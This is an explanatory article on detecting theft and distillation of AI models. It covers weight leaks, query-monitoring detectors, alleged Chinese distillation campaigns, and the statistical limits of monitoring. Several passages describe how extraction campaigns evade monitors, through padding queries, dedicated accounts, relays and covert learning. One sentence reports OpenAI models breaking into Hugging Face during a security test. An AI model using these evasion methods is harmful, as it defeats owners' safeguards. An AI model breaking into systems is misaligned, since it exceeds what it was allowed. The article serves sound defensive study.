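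Anthropic calls its outbound limits "preliminary". It expects them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone notices, which implies that they were not that low in May 2025. Anthropic added that the work had already helped, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. The report gives neither the size of the limits nor a measured detection rate, so an outsider can't judge how reassuring it is when the logs show nothing suspicious. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies of inference verification, but their experiments used openly available models rather than Anthropic's traffic.

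### Registered downloads and known leaks

Some owners let selected people download the weights after registering or signing an agreement. Repeated downloads are normal, because people set up new machines and automated systems fetch the file every time they run. A university may download a model dozens of times through one account. An alarm for unusually many downloads will mostly flag users like these, and it can miss someone who plans to pass the model on, since that takes only one download.

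Registering users does little to track who has a model once the file has leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and after that anyone could get the file without appearing in Meta's records.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers were much like those of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. As far as the public record shows, both leaks were discovered because someone posted the file, not through an access log or a network alarm.

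Registration records can also identify the wrong person. In July 2026 Hugging Face warned that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI later admitted its own models had broken in during a security test. The article mentions no theft of weights, but anyone who obtains a user's credentials could download the restricted models that user has permission to access, and the repository would record the downloads as the user's.

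These cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a thief who wants the weights for an offline attack has good reason to keep them private.

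## Detecting a copy being made through queries

Of the ways to get a copy, only extraction has to involve the live system, because the surrogate's training data doesn't exist until the live model writes it. Somebody has to send every query, and the owner can record it. (The attacker can sometimes leave that to others, and buy answers that ordinary customers have collected.)

Each query leaves a record of its text, the answer, the time and the account that sent it. The account is usually tied to a payment method, and the connection to a network address. A fast theft of the weights is over in hours, but extraction queries arrive before the surrogate is finished, so an owner who notices them halfway through can cut off the extraction and leave the attacker with a worse copy.

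Copying is easier to notice when it takes more queries, and the number depends on what the attacker wants. Most of the extraction experiments by Liu, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 queries, which a busy customer might send in a day. The campaigns that American AI companies reported in 2026 used millions of queries.

A single query rarely reveals that a model is being copied, even in a campaign of that size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Detectors therefore examine groups of queries, and the main choice is which queries to group.

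### One account at a time

Early detectors grouped queries by account. Juuti and colleagues published PRADA in 2019, when most work on extraction concerned image classifiers. A common attack then was to generate many altered versions of a few real pictures to find where the classifier's answer changed. For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture from the same account that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Altering earlier pictures in regular steps produces a different pattern, so PRADA raises an alarm when a standard statistical test shows that the distances fit a bell curve too poorly.

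SEAT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar pictures. To find these pairs, it uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and is trained to give altered versions of one picture similar lists. SEAT is a form of *stateful detection*, which is monitoring that remembers earlier queries and flags new ones that resemble them too closely.

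Both methods rely on the attacker's queries looking artificial. People who extract language models often use natural text instead, such as Wikipedia passages or medical questions, and these queries may be no more alike than a customer's. An attacker can also open a second account, where either detector would start with no query history.

### A window of traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) examines a *traffic window*, a batch of queries that can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service over a short period. The detector checks for a change in the overall mix of queries, which can show up even if each query is plausible on its own.

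An encoder first converts each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window with a batch of past harmless queries, using a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This needs a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for two very different ones. For a harmless batch X and a new window Y,

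MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

The average within each batch leaves out each query's comparison with itself. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. If harmless queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other, an attacker's queries have 0.50, and the average between the two groups is 0.25, then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

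Harmless queries in the window quickly weaken this signal. If the attacker sent a share ρ of the queries, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of only attack queries. If that value is 0.30, the expected MMD² is 0.00075 when the attacker sent 5% of the queries and 0.003 when the attacker sent 10%.

The owner can set the alarm's threshold without examples of attacks. Liu, Guo and Dong repeatedly compare one harmless batch with another and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. They score a new window by averaging its MMD² against 20 harmless batches. This average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold, which probably explains why only 0.3% of harmless windows set off the alarm in their tests, instead of about 5%.

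Those tests paired attack queries from four extraction methods with normal queries from public datasets, in fourteen combinations. Each window held 1,500 queries. For comparison, Liu, Guo and Dong adapted six other detectors, including PRADA and SEAT, to the same set-up.

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Detection rate, 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
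| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The figures for PRADA and SEAT are weak evidence of how well the originals work on image classifiers, because both were adapted to text embeddings. Another detector, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught 70.5% of the most diluted attacks, where only 5% of queries were part of the attack. This was more than MMD caught, but the detector also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

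Owners should be most careful with the 0.3% false alarm rate. A service with 15 million queries a day has 10,000 windows of this size, so even that rate would produce 30 false alarms daily. The real rate could well be higher, because in each test the harmless queries used to set the threshold and those used to measure false alarms came from the same dataset, often a narrow one such as film reviews or news articles. A general chatbot gets much more varied queries, and the mix changes over time.

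An alarm also points to a window and not to an account. Somebody still has to find the 150 attack queries among the 1,500.

### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

The choice of window matters a great deal for a large campaign. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, less than half of a 1,500-query window. A window that covers the whole service has the opposite problem. If the service handled 100 million exchanges a day and the campaigns were spread evenly over 100 days, they would make up 0.16% of the traffic, far below the 5% at which MMD already missed four windows in ten. (Both of those numbers are invented, since Anthropic's post gives neither.)

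The owner therefore has to identify *colluding accounts*, which look unrelated but serve the same extraction campaign. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it describes proxy services that resell access through large networks of such accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

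The three companies Anthropic named are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and the signals were different for each:

- **DeepSeek (over 150,000 exchanges).** The accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. Others had it grade answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic says that request metadata, the technical information sent along with a query, led to specific researchers.
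- **Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million).** Hundreds of accounts of various types used several routes to Claude, which made them harder to recognise as one campaign. Here the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax (over 13 million).** Anthropic relied on metadata and on signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. It noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

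Showing that accounts are connected takes different evidence from showing who is behind them. Shared payment details, network addresses and timing can show a connection, but if a proxy service runs the accounts, that evidence may identify only the proxy service. To identify the proxy service's customer, Anthropic used the metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It states high confidence in all three attributions. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check, for example, the match between a request and a Moonshot employee.

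Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House warning in April and notes that OpenAI had also accused China-based firms earlier in the year. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

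Even if every attribution is right, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that researchers have often seen a model get worse after training on another model's outputs, and that using such data well is itself a research problem. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges but may have got more or less than 1% of the benefit. An owner who detects a campaign knows that somebody collected answers, but not how good the resulting surrogate is.

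Evidence that accounts worked together may also matter in court. LawAI explains in a legal commentary that ordinary outputs are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. The owner's strongest argument is that the distiller used coordinated proxy accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could. To make this argument, the owner needs to have kept records linking the accounts.

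### Recognising the software behind the accounts

Attackers can vary payment and network details fairly easily. A campaign with thousands of accounts also needs software to decide which account sends the next query, and that software can leave a pattern in the timing of the queries. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this software the *dispatcher*. The method uses two timestamps that the model's owner can log for every request, one for when the request arrived and one for when the answer finished.

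Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a query, waits for the full answer, and then sends its next query through whichever account a dispatcher picks. Each account is busy about a fifth of the time, apparently at random. But the number of busy accounts is almost always eight, because whenever one account stops, another starts. Forty unrelated customers who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number would vary much more.

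Khilar measures this with an occupancy ratio:

R = (variance of the group's total requests in progress) / (sum of the variances of the individual accounts).

An account that sends one request at a time and is busy 20% of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If the customers are unrelated, the variance of their total is also about 6.4 and R is about 1. Their total would often drop to five or rise to eleven. For the eight programs, the total barely varies, so R is close to 0.

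Other dispatchers require different statistics. If the programs go through a shared list of accounts in order, neighbouring accounts tend to be busy at the same time, and the owner can reconstruct the order of the list. If each program goes through the list separately, then when an answer on one account ends, a request regularly follows on the same next account.

The most practical way to use timing data is to start from a few accounts that another alarm has already caught. In earlier work, Khilar found that a test of the queries' content identified only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, though it was nearly always right about those. With a fifth of the accounts known, timing data could rank the others within 20 minutes. Khilar tested this on several kinds of dispatcher, among 742 accounts on a test service and among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in records from a commercial service. A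 randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated account 92% to 100% of the time.

A ranking at the bottom of that range would be useful to an investigator but dangerous as a basis for automatic bans. With 3,000 unrelated accounts, an average of 240 (8%) would rank above a campaign account, compared with three at 99.9%.

Searching without any known accounts worked less well, and on the commercial records it failed to find the account rings that Khilar had inserted. The detectors did find two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relaying requests, but one of them turned up only in a second search that he hadn't planned. Of the 68 predictions he fixed before running the experiments, 52 were correct.

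The owner can also run an active test, in which the server randomly delays the end of some answers to one account by a fraction of a second. If requests on a second account then start later after the delayed answers than after the others, the same program is probably using both accounts. Because the delays are random, the owner can calculate how likely this result would be by chance.

An attacker can escape the timing tests by giving each program one account and never switching. This didn't slow the campaign when the service's usage limits were loose, but when they were tight it could cut the campaign's speed to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise have been. Adding random waits of up to 30 seconds didn't hide a dispatcher that rotated through accounts.

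None of this separates attackers from ordinary companies. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own access keys, and its timing data looked like a campaign's. As he puts it, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." An owner would have to check who registered the accounts, since a shared dispatcher needs explaining only when the accounts supposedly belong to strangers.

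### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) extended the accusations to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A and titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

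The agencies describe several routes to the models. Some requests go straight to the owner's interface, while others go through cloud companies or through aggregators, which offer many models in one place and strip out details about the user. A grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", gets around the restrictions on users in China. Teams of developers also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If the owner blocks one route, the software switches to another automatically.

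The advisory names three usage patterns to monitor. The table lists them along with the automatic switching, which an owner can also look for. The harmless explanations are examples of what an investigator would have to rule out.

| Pattern | How a campaign produces it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very high usage for the type of subscription | A team shares one person's subscription | One customer leaves a coding agent running all night |
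| Maximum usage from a new account's first day | New accounts take over from banned ones at full speed | A company moves a finished product over from another provider |
| Traffic on the scale of a large business | Bulk collection of answers | A start-up's app suddenly becomes popular |
| Traffic that reappears elsewhere just after a block | Automatic switching between routes | A company's backup system responds to what looks like an outage |

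These patterns are easy to check because they require only counts and dates, not the text of the queries. The advisory includes no detection or false-alarm rates for the patterns it lists, so an owner would have to measure both on its own traffic.

The owner can test for the last pattern with an experiment instead of waiting for a ban to cause a switch. Khilar mentions his earlier proposal to slow down randomly chosen accounts and see whether their traffic moves to other accounts.

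The agencies also want model owners, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see. If a campaign divides its queries evenly among four providers, each has only a quarter of the evidence, which may be too little to act on. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and with cloud companies.

The advisory's claims about particular companies need careful reading, because its dates for DeepSeek can't all be right as they stand. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

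The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have distilled it without any of the detectors above detecting this.

### Anthropic's October 2026 figures

A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gave the first public estimate of how well the company's defences were working. It cites "early evidence" that the data harvested by distillers fell by around 90% to 99%. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

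Reasoning tokens are the text that Claude writes while it works on a problem, before it responds. Distillers value them because they show a surrogate how to reach an answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text from them in several ways:

- **Restricting where the reasoning can go.** KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, explains that older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning again.
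- **Blocking requests for it.** Two classifiers look for prompts that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning.
- **Banning accounts.** Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands, "often in less than two hours" after an account joins a campaign, in the words that Khilar quotes.

Only the last two are forms of detection. Much of the reduction may come from the first, which makes the reasoning harder to get whether or not Anthropic recognises the person asking, so the estimate can't be used as a detection rate.

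It is also the company's own figure for its own platform. KultureGeek notes that nobody has audited it independently, and that it doesn't show whether attackers have given up or moved to other providers. It also doesn't count Claude's final answers, which a surrogate can learn from too.

Anthropic can also count only the reasoning tokens taken by distillers it knows about. For example, if known distillers took 1,000 million tokens a month before the changes and 50 million afterwards, the measured drop would be 95%. If unnoticed distillers took another 200 million a month in both periods, the true total would have fallen from 1,200 million to 250 million, or 79%. The gap between the measured and true drops would be wider if some known distillers had learned to avoid notice in the meantime.

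Banning an account within two hours achieves more if the next account is hard to open. An account that sends a query every ten seconds makes 720 exchanges in two hours, slightly more than the average account made in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Quick bans would therefore do little against an attacker who can keep getting cheap accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

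Anthropic gave the example of Z.ai, which it said had tried to distil Claude while developing its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### What other customers pay

Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its classifiers. If that rate is per request, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

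KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. A customer blocked by mistake may therefore pay for an answer they never received. Developers who opened accounts after 31 August can no longer edit some earlier parts of a conversation when they use certain new models, and some had to change their software. Anthropic has also lost significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

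Some customers whose queries look like distillation have permission to distil the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The queries can be identical in both cases, so the model's owner has to check its contracts before acting on an alarm.

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends subtly altering the answers when the owner suspects distillation, so that they are less useful as training data. This seems gentler than a ban. The agencies also report that the companies doing the distilling test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so it may not fool a careful attacker. Ordinary customers are less likely to run those tests. A customer who is banned by mistake will probably complain, and the owner can use such complaints to estimate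 its false-alarm rate. A customer who gets slightly worse answers by mistake may never notice, in which case the owner won't learn of the error.

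## What query monitoring cannot detect

Anthropic linked the accounts in the campaigns it reported partly through payment methods, timing and request metadata. An attacker who removes those links leaves the owner with little more than the text of the queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much an owner can learn from that text alone.

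The study is an October preprint by a single independent researcher, and its data differ from what a model owner would have. The data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so they are consumer chats rather than the automated traffic of business customers. Khilar used hashed network addresses in place of accounts, which treats people who share an address as one user and a person whose address changes as several. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed.

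### Ordinary users also act in groups

A detector that looks for unusually coordinated accounts will always find some, because ordinary users' queries can look coordinated too. For example, hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send nearly identical prompts from several accounts.

Suppose the detector gives every group of accounts a score for how distinctive its queries are. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the owner must set the threshold high enough that the most distinctive harmless group stays below it in 99% of weeks. The detector then catches a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than that group. Khilar calls this threshold the *benign-coordination barrier*. It depends only on the customers, so an owner can measure it without having seen a campaign.

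A campaign can also behave exactly like a harmless group that sometimes appears. Let g be the probability that such a group appears in a given week, f the false-alarm rate per week, and d the detection rate. The two kinds of week look the same in the log, so the detector also fires with probability d in the weeks when the harmless group appears. Those alarms are false, and they alone produce a false-alarm rate of g × d. The total false-alarm rate can't be lower than that, so

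g × d ≤ f, and therefore d ≤ f / g.

If f is 1% and g is 5%, then in 100 harmless weeks, about five contain a group like the campaign, and the owner allows one false alarm. Even if that alarm always falls in one of the five weeks, the detector fires in only a fifth of them, so the detection rate is at most 20%.

The bound applies to any detector that uses only the queries, provided that the harmless group appears independently of the rest of the week's traffic. If such groups appear in 1% of weeks or fewer (g ≤ 1%), the bound allows a detection rate of 100%. If they appear every week, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate, and monitoring queries is as useless as it is against offline work.

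An owner can partly get around the bound by monitoring for longer. Students who send maths problems in one week out of twenty won't send them for ten weeks in a row. An attack campaign might, but so might a company that runs the same scripts all year.

### How much an attacker can hide

Most campaigns will differ from ordinary traffic at least slightly, and a small difference adds up. Let D be the evidence from an average week, measured as the logarithm of how many times more probable the week's score is with the campaign than without it. The best possible test then needs about

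ln(1/f) / D weeks,

where f is now the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. For an f of 1%, ln(1/f) is about 4.6. If D is 0.5, the test takes about nine weeks, and an attacker who halves D by imitating users more closely doubles that to eighteen. Khilar also tried a version that an owner could actually run. It limits how much evidence one week can add, so even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to flag.

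The same reasoning limits how many useful queries an attacker can hide, where a useful query is one on the subject the surrogate has to learn. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries are on that subject, and the attacker raises the share slightly, to c. Each query then adds about

(c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

of evidence on average. If the attacker sends n queries, of which m are useful ones beyond the usual pn, then c − p = m/n and the total evidence is m² / (2p(1 − p)n). The attacker has to keep this below ln(1/f), which gives

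m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/f)).

The number of extra useful queries that can go undetected follows a *square-root law*, because the random variation in ordinary traffic grows with the square root of its volume. Four times as many queries can hide only twice as many extra useful ones.

In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were about mathematics, the subject Khilar used. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680, and ordinary users would have sent about 291 of those queries on mathematics anyway. With an f of 1%, the formula gives about 51 extra queries.

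The figure of 51 is small because mathematics is rare in WildChat. If half of all queries on a service were about programming, an attacker who wanted programming answers could send the same total number of queries, make about 9,840 of them useful without differing from ordinary users, and hide about 210 more useful ones.

It also assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. One of Khilar's test campaigns sent mathematics in half of its queries, or about 820 a week, and still escaped all the detectors because nobody knew which accounts to watch. By the formulas above, an ideal monitor watching the right accounts could have had enough evidence after a handful of queries.

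Khilar also considers a monitor that can tell which accounts mostly ask about mathematics, but not which of those are colluding. In an ordinary WildChat week, about 0.25% of accounts mostly ask about mathematics. Among 100,000 accounts, about 14 could collude over twelve weeks without this monitor detecting them.

### The experiment with fifty accounts

To test real detectors, Khilar added campaigns of 50 colluding accounts to weeks of WildChat traffic. Together the accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent about as many as a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

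The monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries and compares them with traffic from the four preceding weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way, scores the group, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in nearly all past weeks. Khilar compared three main versions:

- **The two-scale test** gives most weight to the accounts that differ most from normal.
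- **Hollowed selection** ignores how much each account differs and compares only the direction. Fifty accounts that all lean slightly towards mathematics still lean the same way.
- **Multi-outlier selection** scores up to 20 groups found by direction and keeps the highest score.

Khilar developed these on 56 weeks of conversations, using the last 24 as test weeks. Many of the design choices were made after seeing results from those 24 weeks, so the results are optimistic. Khilar therefore froze the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that were not used in the design. The table gives the share of those 17 weeks in which each version raised an alarm. For campaigns, an alarm counted only if the same traffic without the campaign did not trigger one.

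| What was in the traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign sending maths problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half the queries replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real users' queries, half of them on maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real queries | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
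| Harmless benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The monitor easily caught the naive campaigns in the first row. Detectors that judge one account at a time caught almost none of them in the development weeks. The second row shows the effect of padding, which means mixing ordinary queries into each colluding account. Only hollowed selection still caught padded campaigns, in 50% to 57% of weeks across three campaigns, and in 96% when the monitor examined everyone active that week instead of a smaller sample.

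This monitor largely cannot distinguish distillation from a benchmark run, in which somebody tests a model on a standard set of questions. The two-scale test fired in 79% to 80% of the development weeks to which Khilar added a harmless run of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test was meant to recognise machine-generated training data, but it caught campaigns of human-written questions more often (94%) than generated ones (79%). It detects a group of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their reason.

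That also makes it weak against campaigns without a narrow topic. In the development weeks, it caught 62% of campaigns that sent programming tasks but only 1% of those that sent a broad mix of instructions. A distiller who wants a generally capable surrogate may need such a mix.

The biggest obstacle to using these methods on a real service is the low share of accounts that collude. In the main experiments, 14% to 50% of accounts colluded, because a sample held at most a few hundred accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. When Khilar lowered the share to between 0.4% and 2.5%, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would exceed 2.5% only if they were all active at once on a service with fewer than 960,000 accounts.

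The campaign's signal remained in these larger populations. When Khilar gave the two-scale test the right 50 accounts out of 10,000, their score exceeded the threshold every time. When the test had to select the accounts, it never caught the campaign because it selected other groups. Multi-outlier selection found the right accounts, but only with a threshold set from the test data, which an owner wouldn't have. The best threshold an owner could have set in advance gave 5% false alarms.

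Query text is more useful once other evidence has identified part of a campaign. Starting from 30% of the colluding accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the accounts whose queries were skewed in the same direction. This result also depends on favourable conditions, since the method was given the number of accounts to find.

### Calibrating on real weeks

Khilar found that calibrating a detector on harmless traffic fails if that traffic is too old or too clean. When thresholds were set once on early weeks, with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign.

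A common shortcut is to create artificial weeks of harmless traffic by shuffling queries or accounts. Shuffling removes the patterns caused by homework deadlines and company scripts, which a detector has to tolerate, so the threshold is set too low. Khilar instead used whole past weeks and compared each with the weeks just before it.

Most detectors raised too many false alarms in the development weeks. The target rate was 1%, and the two-scale test met it with 0.7%. The MMD detector from Liu, Guo and Dong had a rate of 11.6%, compared with 0.3% in its developers' own tests.

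The amount of harmless coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by dividing the strength of the strongest pattern shared between accounts by the strength that remained after shuffling the queries. A ratio of 1 would mean that users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks, although both came from the same chat service. An owner would have to keep measuring this ratio, because campaigns are harder to detect when it rises.

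Calibrating on recent weeks is risky if those weeks already contain a campaign. When a campaign grew gradually during the calibration period, the detection rate in the untouched weeks fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen set of older weeks alongside the recent ones and checking how the threshold moves. In the development weeks, comparing traffic with a frozen reference helped only partly, raising the two-scale test's detection rate from 12% to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms.

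### Why a thousand quiet windows prove little

In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 harmless windows, where a window is a sample of one week's accounts. If the windows were independent, the owner could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.3%, because a detector with that rate would raise no alarms in 960 windows only about 5% of the time.

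Khilar drew 40 windows from each of 24 weeks. Windows from the same week share many of the same users, as well as news stories, school deadlines and company scripts. If the detector raises no alarm in one window, it will probably raise none in the other 39 from that week. The experiment is therefore closer to 24 independent observations than to 960.

With n independent weeks and no false alarms, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

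1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector raises no false alarms in 24 independent weeks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about 12%, forty times the limit for 960 independent windows. To show that the rate is below 1%, an owner would need 299 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years. An owner who reads that a detector raised no alarms in thousands of harmless windows should find out how many separate weeks those windows came from.

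Small weekly false alarm rates also add up. At 1.8% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is about 25%, roughly what Khilar observed in the untouched weeks.

### What the undetected campaigns gained

Avoiding detection only helps an attacker if the answers they collect are useful, so Khilar trained a surrogate on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on 400 GSM8K problems. The surrogate was SmolLM2-360M, a small public model that solved only 3.5% of them before this training.

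Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points with 3,000 queries from a naive mathematics campaign. The best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of that gain, and the campaign designed to be hardest to detect raised it by 2.2 points. Liu, Guo and Dong had also found that choosing queries to avoid their detector made the surrogate less accurate, lowering its accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%, according to Khilar.

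Monitoring can be worthwhile even when it misses a campaign, if avoiding detection forces the attacker to make mostly queries they don't need. The undetected campaigns had too few queries that were both useful to the attacker and typical of ordinary users.

The 42% figure is uncertain. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400, and Khilar trained the surrogate only twice for each campaign. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, not from a live model.

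The disadvantage of padding queries disappeared when the surrogate already had the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, apparently because it only had to learn how to present its answers. Padded queries worked equally well for it. The companies that Anthropic accused already train strong models of their own, so hiding their queries may hinder them very little in getting some of what they want.

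### A limit from cryptography

Khilar's bound requires harmless users who behave like the campaign. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) identifies a different kind of limit, based on what a monitor can feasibly compute. In the paper, someone learns an unknown function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, while an observer reads both. In extraction, the function is the live model and the observer is the owner's monitor.

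Learning is *covert* if an efficient program could forge the query log from random inputs and their outputs, without knowing what the learner is trying to find out. If no efficient observer can tell the forged log from the real one, the real log reveals no more than random examples would. The learner uses a secret to interpret the answers, and without that secret the queries look random.

The proof relies on a problem called *learning parity with noise*. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they report whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but some of the reports are wrong. The problem is to find the secret positions from the strings and reports. This would take only simple algebra if every report were right. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient method exists when some are wrong.

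Assuming a strong version of this, Canetti and Karchmer prove that someone can covertly learn decision trees, which are models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests on the input. They conclude that covert learning could get past defences that monitor queries. Karchmer developed the application to model theft in a 2023 paper. Anand, Caro and colleagues write in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) that covert learning can fool any polynomial-time detector of model stealing, which in practice means any detector fast enough to run on large inputs.

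The argument has several conditions:

- The noisy parity problem must really be hard.
- The monitor's computing power must be limited. An observer with unlimited power could solve the parity problem and see through the disguise.
- The model must be hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

The last condition is little reassurance to an owner. Anand and colleagues point out that if random examples were enough to learn the model, the attacker could send random queries and would have no strategy to hide.

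The greater obstacle to applying the decision-tree result to language models is that its disguised queries resemble random strings of bits. Chatbot customers don't send such strings, so even a crude monitor would notice them. The result would directly threaten chatbots only if somebody found a version whose queries resembled ordinary text. Anand and colleagues write that there has been little progress on new algorithms for the original model, perhaps because its requirements are so strict.

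The proof also covers only queries and answers. It doesn't protect an attacker whose accounts share a credit card.

### Relayed requests

An attacker who runs a chatbot can forward each customer's request to the live model, pass the answer back, and keep both as training data, without having to write any queries. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this with live conversations, some containing sensitive information.

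Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), as cited by Khilar, describes one relay that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Another relay handled more than 12 million exchanges in fourteen days.

The largest campaign in the same report, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, was far easier to notice. It ran more than 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, an average of several hundred per account per day. Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. A relay of real requests does not produce such high volume per account, and it may not repeat a prompt.

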